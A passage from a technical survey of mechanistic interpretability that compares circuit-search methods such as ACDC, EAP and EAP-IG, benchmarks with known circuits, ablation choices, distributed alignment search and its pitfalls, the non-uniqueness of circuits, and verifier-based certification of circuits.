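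The metric also limits what the search can find. For IOI, researchers often use the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". A component that raises both scores equally has no effect on it. KL divergence would register the change, but it doesn't work with EAP. On the clean prompt, the divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. EAP-IG avoids this by using blended prompts.

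Some components, which Conmy and colleagues call negative heads, reduce the network's performance on a task. ACDC missed them when it used the logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds. A circuit that leaves them out can score higher on the task than one that describes the network more accurately. Ranking edges by the absolute size of their effects makes it possible to include these harmful components.

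A stricter threshold keeps fewer unnecessary edges but drops more genuine ones. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that kept 1–2% of the network's edges and recovered at least 85% of its performance. Researchers without such a target should run the search at several thresholds and report how the circuit changes.

Searching over whole components instead of edges greatly reduces the number of possible subsets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 multilayer perceptrons, which allow about 10^47 subsets, compared with about 10^9,780 subsets of edges. But keeping a head keeps all its connections, so the result doesn't show which of those connections the behaviour depends on.

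Syed and colleagues recommend combining methods by using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which improved their results. ACDC can't recover an edge that EAP has discarded, so the EAP step should keep a generous number of edges. *AtP* proposes checking for missed components by ablating random groups of the discarded ones and measuring the effect. This gives a statistical limit on how large an effect any missed component could have, without testing every component separately.

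## Scoring circuit searches against known circuits

Ablating everything outside a circuit shows whether the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, but not whether the network itself uses the circuit's edges. To count the edges a search misses or wrongly includes, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. They can work out the circuit by hand, compile a program into weights, or train a network to keep a circuit they chose.

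### Circuits worked out by hand

Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC against three circuits that other researchers had found by hand in language models. Two are in GPT-2 small. One of these is the IOI circuit, and the other completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The third circuit, in a small four-layer model, fills in variable names in Python documentation.

Conmy and colleagues warned that the known circuits used for scoring probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. The original description of the IOI circuit, for example, links groups of attention heads, so they connected every head in one group to every head in the next. This gave 1,041 edges, many of which may do nothing. At a low threshold, ACDC also reported heads not mentioned in the original study. Scoring counts these as false positives, but they may belong in the circuit.

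The documentation circuit is a worse reference. On average, the full model scores the correct variable name 0.48 above the wrong ones, while the 37-edge reference circuit scores it 1.6 below them. A search that matched this reference perfectly would return a circuit that tends to get the task wrong. Two of the heads in the original hand-made circuit turned out to be irrelevant, and ACDC found a head that the original researchers had left out and later added.

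### Circuits built into a network

Tracr compiles programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. One program outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x", so the input y, x, z, x, w gives 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4. The compiled network has two layers with one attention head each, but the first layer's head and the second layer's multilayer perceptron do nothing. The mechanism is certain because the compiler put it there, but the weights differ from those that training produces.

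*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits, most of them based on programs that Tracr compiles into transformers. For each program, the researchers train a new network to carry out the same computation in matching components. Training swaps activations between inputs and requires the output to change as it would in the compiled network. It also penalizes any effect that components outside the circuit have on the output. An earlier training method without this penalty failed to produce the correct circuits.

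These references are more trustworthy than hand-made ones, but training can fail. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, used the same procedure on 30 more programs and rejected 21 of the networks because they did not reproduce their program's behaviour. They also found that one released *InterpBench* model was defective and that 48 others had the same circuits as 8 models they kept, so the benchmark contains far fewer independent tests than its size suggests.

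The models in *InterpBench* are also very small, and each has only one circuit, whereas a language model runs many at once. *InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on these models will not work on large language models. This assumes that the search caused the failure, but a low score can also result from a problem with the reference circuit.

### The reference circuit depends on the ablation

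Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr networks, the one that computes the share of x's and one that reverses a list. They varied the threshold and plotted the share of true edges found against the share of other edges wrongly reported. The area under this curve is 1 if some threshold perfectly separates true edges from the rest. ACDC scored 0.679 on the first network and 0.200 on the second with corrupted-input ablation, and 1.000 on both with zero ablation.

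*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined the reference circuits and found an explanation for this result other than a weakness in the search. In the first network, one edge runs from the input to the second layer's attention head, which uses it only to get each character's position. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted inputs, so swapping in the corrupted activation changes nothing. Zero ablation, however, deletes the position information and breaks the network.

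The reference included this edge because it listed the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues replaced that list with the edges needed under corrupted-input ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly. Miller's team had also changed the other two methods to score edges instead of whole components, but ACDC already worked with edges, so its apparent failures came from the mismatch between the two kinds of ablation.

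Even a compiled program therefore has no single true circuit until someone specifies the ablation. The choice depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the network output a name, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name it outputs. Researchers can also change the corrupted inputs, as Conmy and colleagues did when they randomized the position information so that the search could detect components that depend only on position.

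A mismatch in ablation methods may also explain why zero ablation did badly on IOI, since the original researchers tested their circuit with mean ablation. ACDC scored 0.869 against that circuit with corrupted inputs but 0.539 with zeros. Part of that drop could also come from zeros giving later layers unfamiliar input.

The choice of ablation also affects faithfulness scores. The original IOI study reported that its circuit recovered 87% of the full network's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges instead of whole components, the median recovery was well over 100%. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Researchers should state which ablation defines a reference circuit and use the same one when scoring searches against it.

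### Missed and invented edges on InterpBench

Yin and colleagues counted the errors made by their regression method CircuitLasso and by two gradient methods, EAP-IG and EAP, on 16 *InterpBench* cases. Missed edges made up about 81% of the errors for CircuitLasso, 75% for EAP-IG and 72% for EAP. CircuitLasso wrongly included an average of 0.44 edges per case, compared with 0.54 for EAP-IG and 0.85 for EAP.

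These figures are hard to interpret without the sizes of the circuits. The 16 circuits have only 53 true edges in total, and nine of the circuits have two edges each. The table adds up the published counts over all the cases. The counts are averages of three trials, so they are not whole numbers.

| Method | Edges reported | Correct | Invented | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
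| EAP | 31.0 | 17.3 | 13.7 | 35.7 | 56% | 33% |
| EAP-IG | 35.3 | 26.7 | 8.7 | 26.3 | 75% | 50% |
| CircuitLasso | 29.7 | 22.7 | 7.0 | 30.3 | 76% | 43% |

The best of the three methods missed half the true edges, and about a quarter of the edges it reported were false. CircuitLasso reported the fewest false edges per case, mainly because it reported fewer edges overall, and its precision is almost the same as EAP-IG's. In three cases it found no true edges and returned an empty or nearly empty circuit.

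Case 21 was the hardest. Its circuit has 8 edges. EAP-IG returned 7, of which 2 were correct, so its precision was 2/7 (29%) and its recall was 2/8 (25%). It had 11 errors: 5 incorrect edges and 6 missed ones. An empty circuit would have had only 8 errors, all missed edges.

An empty circuit is a useful baseline for the other cases too. It would make 53 errors in total, compared with about 49 for EAP, 37 for CircuitLasso and 35 for EAP-IG. By this measure, EAP is barely better than reporting nothing. But the measure doesn't include the value of locating a mechanism, and a researcher may prefer a half-correct list to no list.

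The invented edges are concentrated in a few cases. All of CircuitLasso's come from cases 13 and 21, and in case 13 every method reported two edges, both wrong. In each of the nine circuits with two edges, EAP-IG found one edge, missed the other and invented none. The missed edge may carry information that doesn't vary between inputs, like the position edge in the Tracr network, in which case neither corrupting the input nor running a regression would reveal it. If so, some of these misses come from a mismatch between what the methods can detect and what the reference circuit includes.

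Repeating the search would not have revealed most of these errors. In 11 of the 16 cases, all three methods made the same number of errors in every trial. CircuitLasso's mistakes must come from its objective rather than from a failure to optimize it, because its regression is convex.

Yin and colleagues consider invented edges more harmful in practice than missed ones. This is reasonable for someone who will spend time interpreting each edge, but not for someone who wants to disable a behaviour or rule out a mechanism.

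The study also included an IOI task. Its averages over all 17 tasks imply about 12 errors on IOI for EAP and about 16 for each of the other two methods. EAP made the most errors on the 16 small tasks but the fewest on IOI, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to other tasks.

### Why a high ranking score can hide errors

Many studies report only the area under the curve described above. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Circuits are sparse, so this probability can be high even when most of the top-ranked edges are false.

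Suppose a network has 262 edges and 15 of them are true. A search ranks 12 false edges first, then all 15 true ones, then the remaining 235. Each true edge outranks 235 of the 247 false ones, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.95. But a circuit made of the top 15 edges contains 12 false edges and only 3 true ones, so its precision and recall are both 20%.

Tan and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they ran several searches on 16 networks with known circuits. The table shows the median area under the curve, then the median precision and recall when the reported circuit could be no larger than the true one. The last column is the average behaviour gap, which measures how far the performance of circuits of different sizes is from the full network's (lower is better). Subnetwork Probing is an older method, related to edge pruning, that also learns a mask by gradient descent.

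| Method | Area under curve | Precision | Recall | Behaviour gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork Probing (edges) | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |

The areas for the first three methods are close to 1, yet each typically missed more than 40% of the true edges. In the median network, only 5.7% of edges were true, so guessing would have had far lower precision than these methods.

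The rankings also depend on how researchers draw the curve. These areas use every possible threshold for the gradient methods. When Tan and colleagues instead used circuits of ten fixed sizes, EAP-IG had the highest median and ACDC fell behind two newer methods. One of these, adapted from a tool for explaining graph neural networks, had a median of 0.950 with ten sizes but 0.887 with all thresholds. Small differences in this score are therefore poor evidence that one search is better than another. Precision and recall at a stated circuit size are more informative.

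### How benchmarks score real models

No established method yields a unique, provably correct circuit for a real language model, so benchmarks on real models score behaviour instead. The best known is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), which has two tracks that together cover four tasks and five models. In the circuit track, researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for each component. The benchmark plots each circuit's faithfulness against its size and computes the area under the curve.

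This score has two versions. One is the area under the curve, which rewards high performance. The other is the area between the curve and 1, the full network's level, which rewards similarity to the full network. When a circuit outperforms the network, for example because it leaves out negative heads, the excess raises the first score but counts as an error in the second. The behaviour gap in the table above is the second version.

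Mueller and colleagues found that gradient attribution and mask learning did best in the circuit track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a later competition that used the benchmark, where combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose effect on the behaviour was unstable. The success of combining methods suggests that individual methods make partly different errors.

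The second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a given variable. A supervised method that learns the relevant directions from examples did best. SAE latents did no better than the model's neurons. This is further evidence that a dictionary's latents may not match the variables a model uses.

A good faithfulness score doesn't show that a search found the right edges. In the table, Subnetwork Probing has a much smaller behaviour gap than EAP, but EAP has higher precision and recall, so someone who could measure only behaviour would choose the method that was worse at finding the circuit. *InterpBench* also found that ACDC was substantially better than Subnetwork Probing at identifying true circuits, and about equal to EAP-IG. Mask learning may do better on real models partly because it optimizes almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures.

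The range of circuit sizes also weakens the link between this score and the true circuit. Tan and colleagues measured the area on a linear scale over circuits that kept between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, so circuits that kept more than 20% account for 80% of the range. True circuits are usually much smaller, so the score depends mostly on circuits with many unnecessary edges. For researchers who want a small circuit, faithfulness at that size is a better measure than the total area.

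### Learning to search from known circuits

The searches described so far start from scratch on each network and task. Tan and colleagues instead trained a graph neural network on 25 model-task pairs with known circuits, then used it to find circuits in 16 held-out pairs. Its inputs for each edge are the clean and corrupted activations and the gradients. It also passes information between edges whose computations connect, because the effect of removing one edge can depend on another.

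The interaction between two edges is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. For the two backup heads in the previous section, the separate effects are zero and the joint effect is −1, so the interaction is −1. A method that gives each edge an independent score can't represent this interaction.

Such a method can score well by memorizing a circuit if a test network has the same circuit as a training network. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues grouped pairs with matching programs or circuits and put each group entirely in the training set or the test set. The largest test network had 1,520 edges, compared with 262 for the largest training network.

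With ten fixed circuit sizes, the learned search had a median area of 0.946 on the unseen pairs, which was competitive with methods run separately on each network. But when its circuits could be no larger than the true ones, its median precision was 0.534 and its median recall 0.462, both lower than for ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. Without the exchange of information between edges, the area fell only to 0.926, but precision fell to 0.381 and recall to 0.300, so the area alone understates how much it helps to know how edges connect.

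These results show that some of what a search learns from one built network carries over to another, but the experiment did not test whether any of it carries over to a language model. Every network came from a compiled program and the same kind of training, and none had the normalization layers that typical transformers have. The method also needs known circuits to learn from, and the only reliable ones available are in networks like these.

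## Testing whether a circuit is unique and stable

Researchers who score a search against a known circuit assume that there is only one right answer. They can test this assumption in a very small network by listing every possible circuit and checking which ones work. In a language model, they can only repeat the search under different conditions and compare the results.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

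The XOR network mentioned earlier has two hidden layers of three units. Méloux and colleagues found 85 working circuits in it, with an average of 535.8 readings each. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted. To read a circuit's units as logic gates, they chose a cut-off for each unit and counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. A reading is valid if the gates fit together consistently and produce XOR.

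One circuit can be interpreted in two ways. For example, suppose the inputs are A and B, two hidden units compute u₁ = A + B and u₂ = 2 − A − B, and the later layers output 1 minus half the distance between u₁ and u₂.

| Inputs | u₁ | u₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, u₁ means "at least one input is 1" and u₂ means "not both are 1", and the output is 1 when both units are on. With a cut-off of 1.5, u₁ means "both are 1" and u₂ means "neither is 1", and the output is 1 when both units are off. Both readings fit every activation, but u₁ represents something different in each.

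Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a second XOR network, which had 59 working circuits and 114,230 readings. One of those circuits had 24 readings, and a unit in it computed "not both" in half of them and "neither" in the other half.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are too low because they include only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

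A better optimizer can't choose among these 85 circuits because they all have the best possible score. If a search picked one at random, two runs would agree about 1% of the time. A search with no randomness would return the same circuit every time, even though 84 others score equally well, so agreement between runs is not evidence that a circuit is unique. Preferring simpler circuits doesn't solve the problem either, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation.

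### Starting from a hypothesis

Researchers can also start with a proposed algorithm and look for it in the network. They test the proposal with interchange interventions, which replace some of the network's activations on one input (the base) with the corresponding activations on another input (the source).

For example, an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If some part of the network stores this variable, copying that part's activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

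Interchange interventions are a stricter test than reading activations. In the XOR example, suppose both inputs are 1 and we replace u₁ with the value it takes when only one input is 1. The first reading predicts an output of 0 and the second predicts 1. The network outputs ½, so both readings fail.

A variable may be spread over many units, so researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it:

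1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables and a layer of the network.
2. Apply a reversible map to the layer's activations, and treat the first few of the resulting coordinates as the variable. In the original method the map is a rotation.
3. Replace those coordinates on the base input with their values on the source input, reverse the map and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the map by gradient descent until the output matches what the algorithm gives after the same replacement.
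5. Measure how often the outputs match on new pairs of inputs. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In the network with 85 circuits, Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. An algorithm can fit in several places if the network computes a value in one layer and copies it to the next, because replacing the value in either layer then has the same effect. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a given network and algorithm need not be unique.

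### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS becomes uninformative if the map is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves the same task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that every possible output can be reached from some activation in each layer, and that the network has enough units to hold the algorithm's variables.

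Roughly, the proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can encode which two inputs the researcher combined and convert the result into an activation that produces the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

This can happen in practice too. The researchers applied DAS with a flexible map to language models with random weights, which can't perform the IOI task (completing a sentence with the right name). They reached 100% accuracy for an algorithm that tracks the order of the names, but the map did poorly on names it had not seen in training. For a different task, they tried an algorithm that stores the first input. No map scored much above 50%, which they attribute to the map's limited capacity. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but doesn't guarantee that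 training will find it.

One response is to allow only simple maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps we allow, and describes evidence for linear ones. For instance, a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both matching or both differing) did not store the expected variables in separate groups of units, but a rotation was enough to reveal them. The paper also reports that, as of 2025, nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks can do so.

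Results from Sutter and colleagues partly support this restriction. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned the task. A linear map's accuracy rose at roughly the same time as the model's. But it was sometimes higher than the model's, so linear maps may also add something the model lacks.

### Linear maps can mislead too

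*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can find a variable that the network doesn't use. For example, a simplified adding network might have a state made up of two numbers, c and t. Here, c is 1 if the sum needs a carry and −1 if not, but nothing later in the network uses it. Normally, t is 0. Changing it to −1 lowers the answer by ten, and changing it to 1 raises the answer by ten.

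Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are c + t and t − c (apart from scale), and treat c + t as the carry variable:

| | c | t | c + t | t − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 27 + 64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Source: 18 + 11 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Base after the replacement | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The replacement changes t to −1, so the network outputs 81, as the algorithm predicts. The network's output also matches the prediction for every other pair of inputs. The test therefore gives perfect accuracy for a variable that the network doesn't use to add. The researchers call this a parasite feature, because the map joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output.

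Earlier researchers had been unable to find the carry variable for addition in Llama 3.1 8B with a rotation. Later researchers made the interventions work by allowing one extra linear transformation of just two coordinates. But when they removed those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of its additions right, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. The model therefore hardly depends on them, although other components may have compensated for the loss.

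They also trained a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. An analyst would reject that result immediately, but the carry variable could mislead them because it sounds plausible.

Anyone using DAS should add several checks. Running the same search on a model with random weights gives a null baseline, testing on new names or numbers exposes memorization, and removing the supposed variable shows whether the model needs it. The researchers also moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane found by the map and recorded the output at each. With a genuine variable, normal inputs already lay in the region that produces their own output, whereas with the parasite features they lay in a neutral region and left it only under intervention.

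### Repeating a circuit search

In a language model, a researcher can test a circuit's stability by changing one part of the search at a time.

| What changes | What a different circuit would suggest |
|---|---|
| New prompts of the same kind | Noisy scores, or several circuits that work equally well |
| Reworded prompts | The circuit depends on the wording |
| Random seed or order of edges | The result depends on the path of the search |
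| Threshold or circuit size | Some edges are close to the cut-off |
| Type of ablation | The two searches answer different questions |

Gradient methods such as EAP-IG score each edge by averaging over prompts, so the choice of prompts can affect the ranking. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, which found that such scores vary widely between inputs. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 0.10 and 0.08, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, with independent errors. The weaker edge would rank higher about 39% of the time with 100 prompts, and about 0.2% of the time with 10,000.

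More prompts can therefore distinguish noise from non-identifiability. If repeated searches agree more as the number of prompts grows, noise caused much of the disagreement. If agreement levels off, several circuits probably work equally well.

Circuits can also vary with the wording of the prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits grouped into families by prompt template. A circuit averaged over all templates could hide these differences.

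### Different circuits for the same task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports the largest of these stability tests. It uses a copying task in which the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should predict the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times in each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, with new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

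They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared edges by the number that appear in either circuit.

| Model size | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
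| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

An overlap of 0.385 means two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their edges. Random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.014. The search is therefore finding real structure, but a single run gives an unreliable list of edges. Changing the word frequency reduced the overlap only slightly more than repeating the search did.

Despite these differences, the circuits performed similarly. When the researchers tested a circuit on prompts from another run in the same band, its accuracy barely changed. Edges found in only one band helped 81–97% as much on the other bands as on their own. In models with more than 70M parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

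The researchers conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism. To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for these two rules. In those models, the overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

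This control is convincing evidence that the method can separate rules that give different answers, but it doesn't show that the method could separate two mechanisms that give the same answer. The 85 XOR circuits would all pass a test on one another's inputs, because they all compute XOR. The shared edges strengthen the case for one copying mechanism, since they connect many of the induction heads and previous-token heads that earlier work had linked to copying. But the researchers acknowledge that showing whether the model contains redundant mechanisms would require ablating several circuits.

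Their results also depend on testing individual edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. In the 1.4B model, doing this raised the accuracy of the edges shared by all five conditions by 85 percentage points, so this method can make an incomplete circuit look complete.

### How to combine repeated searches

The best way to combine several circuits depends on how the researcher will use them. Suppose heads A and B can each do the same job, and each search keeps one of them at random. After three searches, there is a 75% chance that neither head is in all three circuits, so keeping only the edges common to all three would probably discard both heads. This may be why the edges shared by all five conditions performed so poorly in the 1.4B model.

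A majority vote keeps whichever head appeared more often. This gives a compact circuit that works, and it raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in the copying study. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour should instead combine the edges from all the searches. The combined set has a 75% chance of including both heads after three searches and about a 94% chance after five.

### Testing published circuits

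Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. A strict test also checks whether the circuit is necessary by ablating it and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

A researcher can also start from a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations, instead of ablating a clean run. Miller and colleagues point out that this lets information from the clean prompt travel through edges outside the circuit. A circuit can therefore seem sufficient when it depends on edges it doesn't include.

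By 2024, researchers were applying such tests to circuits from earlier papers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites two of these studies, by Shi and colleagues and by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, as evidence that many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both properties. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the well-known IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

An average score can hide failures of this kind. If a circuit's KL divergence from the full model is 0.1 on 95% of prompts and 4 on the other 5%, the average is only about 0.3. Researchers should therefore also report the worst cases and look for what they have in common.

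Comparing a circuit with random ones is a much weaker test. Even a poor circuit could pass, because a random set of edges will rarely connect the input to the output in a useful way. Each of the 75 copying circuits beat 100 random circuits of the same size, which a circuit no better than random would do about 1% of the time.

The copying circuits did much better on necessity. Ablating the circuit while keeping every other edge reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases, and to at most 0.44% in the rest. So the model had no completely separate backup circuit on these prompts. This test can't rule out a backup that shares an essential edge with the reported circuit, because ablating that edge would disable both.

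### Whether non-uniqueness is a defect

Some researchers accept several explanations, as long as each is useful for prediction and control. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motion using either forces or energies. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute about DAS in which critics argued that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways, and the other side defended the method as useful for prediction and control.

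Méloux and colleagues reply that pluralism usually involves explanations with different purposes or levels of detail. Their explanations of XOR have the same purpose and level of detail but still contradict one another about what a given unit computes. If an explanation is supposed to describe how the network works, at most one of these can be right. They suggest adding stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for every component left out, but accept that a unique explanation may be unachievable.

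The parasite features show that an explanation's usefulness has to be judged by more than the interventions used to find it. Researchers can change Llama's answer by ten by changing the carry variable, so the variable passes a test of control. But if the model used this variable to add, we would expect removing it to damage addition, and it did not.

On either view, finding one circuit doesn't show that nothing else in the network produces the behaviour. If several explanations can be valid together, there may be others besides the one found, and if only one is correct, current criteria can't identify it. A claim of absence has to cover every circuit that could produce the behaviour, including those the search did not return.

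To support such a claim, researchers only need to find a set of edges whose removal disables every working circuit, even if there are several. With backup heads A and B, that means removing both. In a tiny network, researchers can find such a set from the full list of circuits. In a language model, they can ablate all the edges found in repeated searches, check whether the behaviour survives, and search again in what remains. If the behaviour disappears, they have evidence that no other circuit produces it on the prompts and under the ablation they tested. A backup may still appear on other prompts.

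## Proving that a circuit or explanation holds

Most of the circuit tests described so far run the network on chosen inputs. A proof covers every input in a stated region, including untested ones. Suppose a network's output is x + 10 × ReLU(x − 0.9) for inputs between 0 and 1, and a proposed circuit keeps only the x term. The two agree exactly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but at x = 1 they differ by 1.

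With a single input, random sampling would soon find this gap. In an image, a similar unit might become active only when 20 pixels are all in the top tenth of their range, which happens in one random sample out of 10²⁰. A verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, doesn't need to find such an input because it calculates with ranges, like the interval proofs for fixed points. In the single-input example, ReLU(x − 0.9) lies between 0 and 0.1, so the circuit's output is never more than 1 away from the network's.

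### Certifying a circuit near chosen inputs

Hadad and colleagues build a verifier into the circuit search. Verifiers normally check one network, but checking a circuit means comparing it with the full network, so they join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs. In the example above, the network's output ranges from 0 to 2 and the circuit's from 0 to 1. Bounding each output separately would show only that the difference lies between −1 and 2. In the joined network, the x terms cancel, so the difference must lie between 0 and 1.

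They certify two properties:

- Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's for every input in a small region around the chosen examples. Everything outside the circuit stays fixed at a constant, such as zero.
- Patching robustness keeps the circuit's input fixed and varies the ablation. The full network runs on a nearby input, and its activations replace those outside the circuit. The circuit's output must stay within δ whichever nearby input supplies them.

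The search visits each part of the network once and removes it only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still has the property. The parts are neurons or filters (units that detect one small pattern anywhere in an image). The table compares this search with one that only tests the circuit on three sample images.

| Task | Parts in network | Kept by sampling | Sampled circuits that are input-robust | Kept by proof | Time for proof |
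|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | About 30 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The circuits found by proof are robust by construction and have only a few more parts than those found by sampling. The sampling search takes less than a second, but most of its circuits fail somewhere in the region.

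The number of circuits that fail depends on how agreement is defined. In the table's digit results, the correct digit's score could change by up to 2. When the researchers instead required the correct digit to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed, but only 6% passed when every digit's score had to stay within 4 of the network's.

The regions are also very small. Each pixel of a digit can change by at most 0.01, less than 3 of 255 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. Raising this limit to 0.05 increased the certified circuit to 28.8 neurons, most of the network.

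A small region makes patching robustness too easy to achieve. If the nearby input is almost identical to the original, the replacement activations barely differ from the original ones, so even an empty circuit could pass. On digits, widening the region from 0.005 to 0.05 doubled the certified circuit from 11.3 neurons to 23.2. On photographs, with a much stricter tolerance, the certified circuit kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, which is too many to explain much.

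### Four grades of minimality

A certified circuit can still contain unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, and the six-node XOR network from earlier illustrates them. Its output is x₂, and its nodes include v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁ and v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | The circuit needs at least one of its parts | v₁ to v₅ |
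| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

Higher grades of minimality usually take more tests. The binary search described earlier guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit, while repeated greedy sweeps over n parts can take around n²/2 tests to reach a locally minimal one.

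A single greedy sweep of n tests is enough for subset-minimality if the criterion is monotonic, which means that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. If removing a part breaks the circuit during the sweep, any subset of what remains must also fail, because adding parts to a working subset would give a working circuit. The search therefore doesn't need to test that part again. The XOR network is not monotonic, since v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together do not.

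Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both kinds of robustness makes the criterion monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must include the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region must be one that a single input there could produce. The second condition is demanding, because two neurons that read the same pixels usually can't take any pair of values.

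One way to find the smallest circuit is to use blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks the full network. If the criterion is monotonic, every working circuit must contain at least one part from every blocking set. For example, if heads A and B back each other up, {A, B} is a blocking set, and every working circuit includes A or B. The smallest collection with a part from every blocking set is therefore the smallest working circuit.

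Listing only some of the blocking sets still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. The researchers listed blocking sets of up to three neurons for 50 images of digits. Some circuits found by greedy search matched the limit, so no smaller circuit could exist for those images. This took thousands of verifier runs per image. In GPT-2 small, a similar search over edges would have about 6 trillion groups of three to check.

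### Certifying that a circuit is stable

Circuit searches can return different circuits when researchers change the examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify which components would survive such changes. Their method works with any circuit search:

1. Delete each example with probability p and run the search on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
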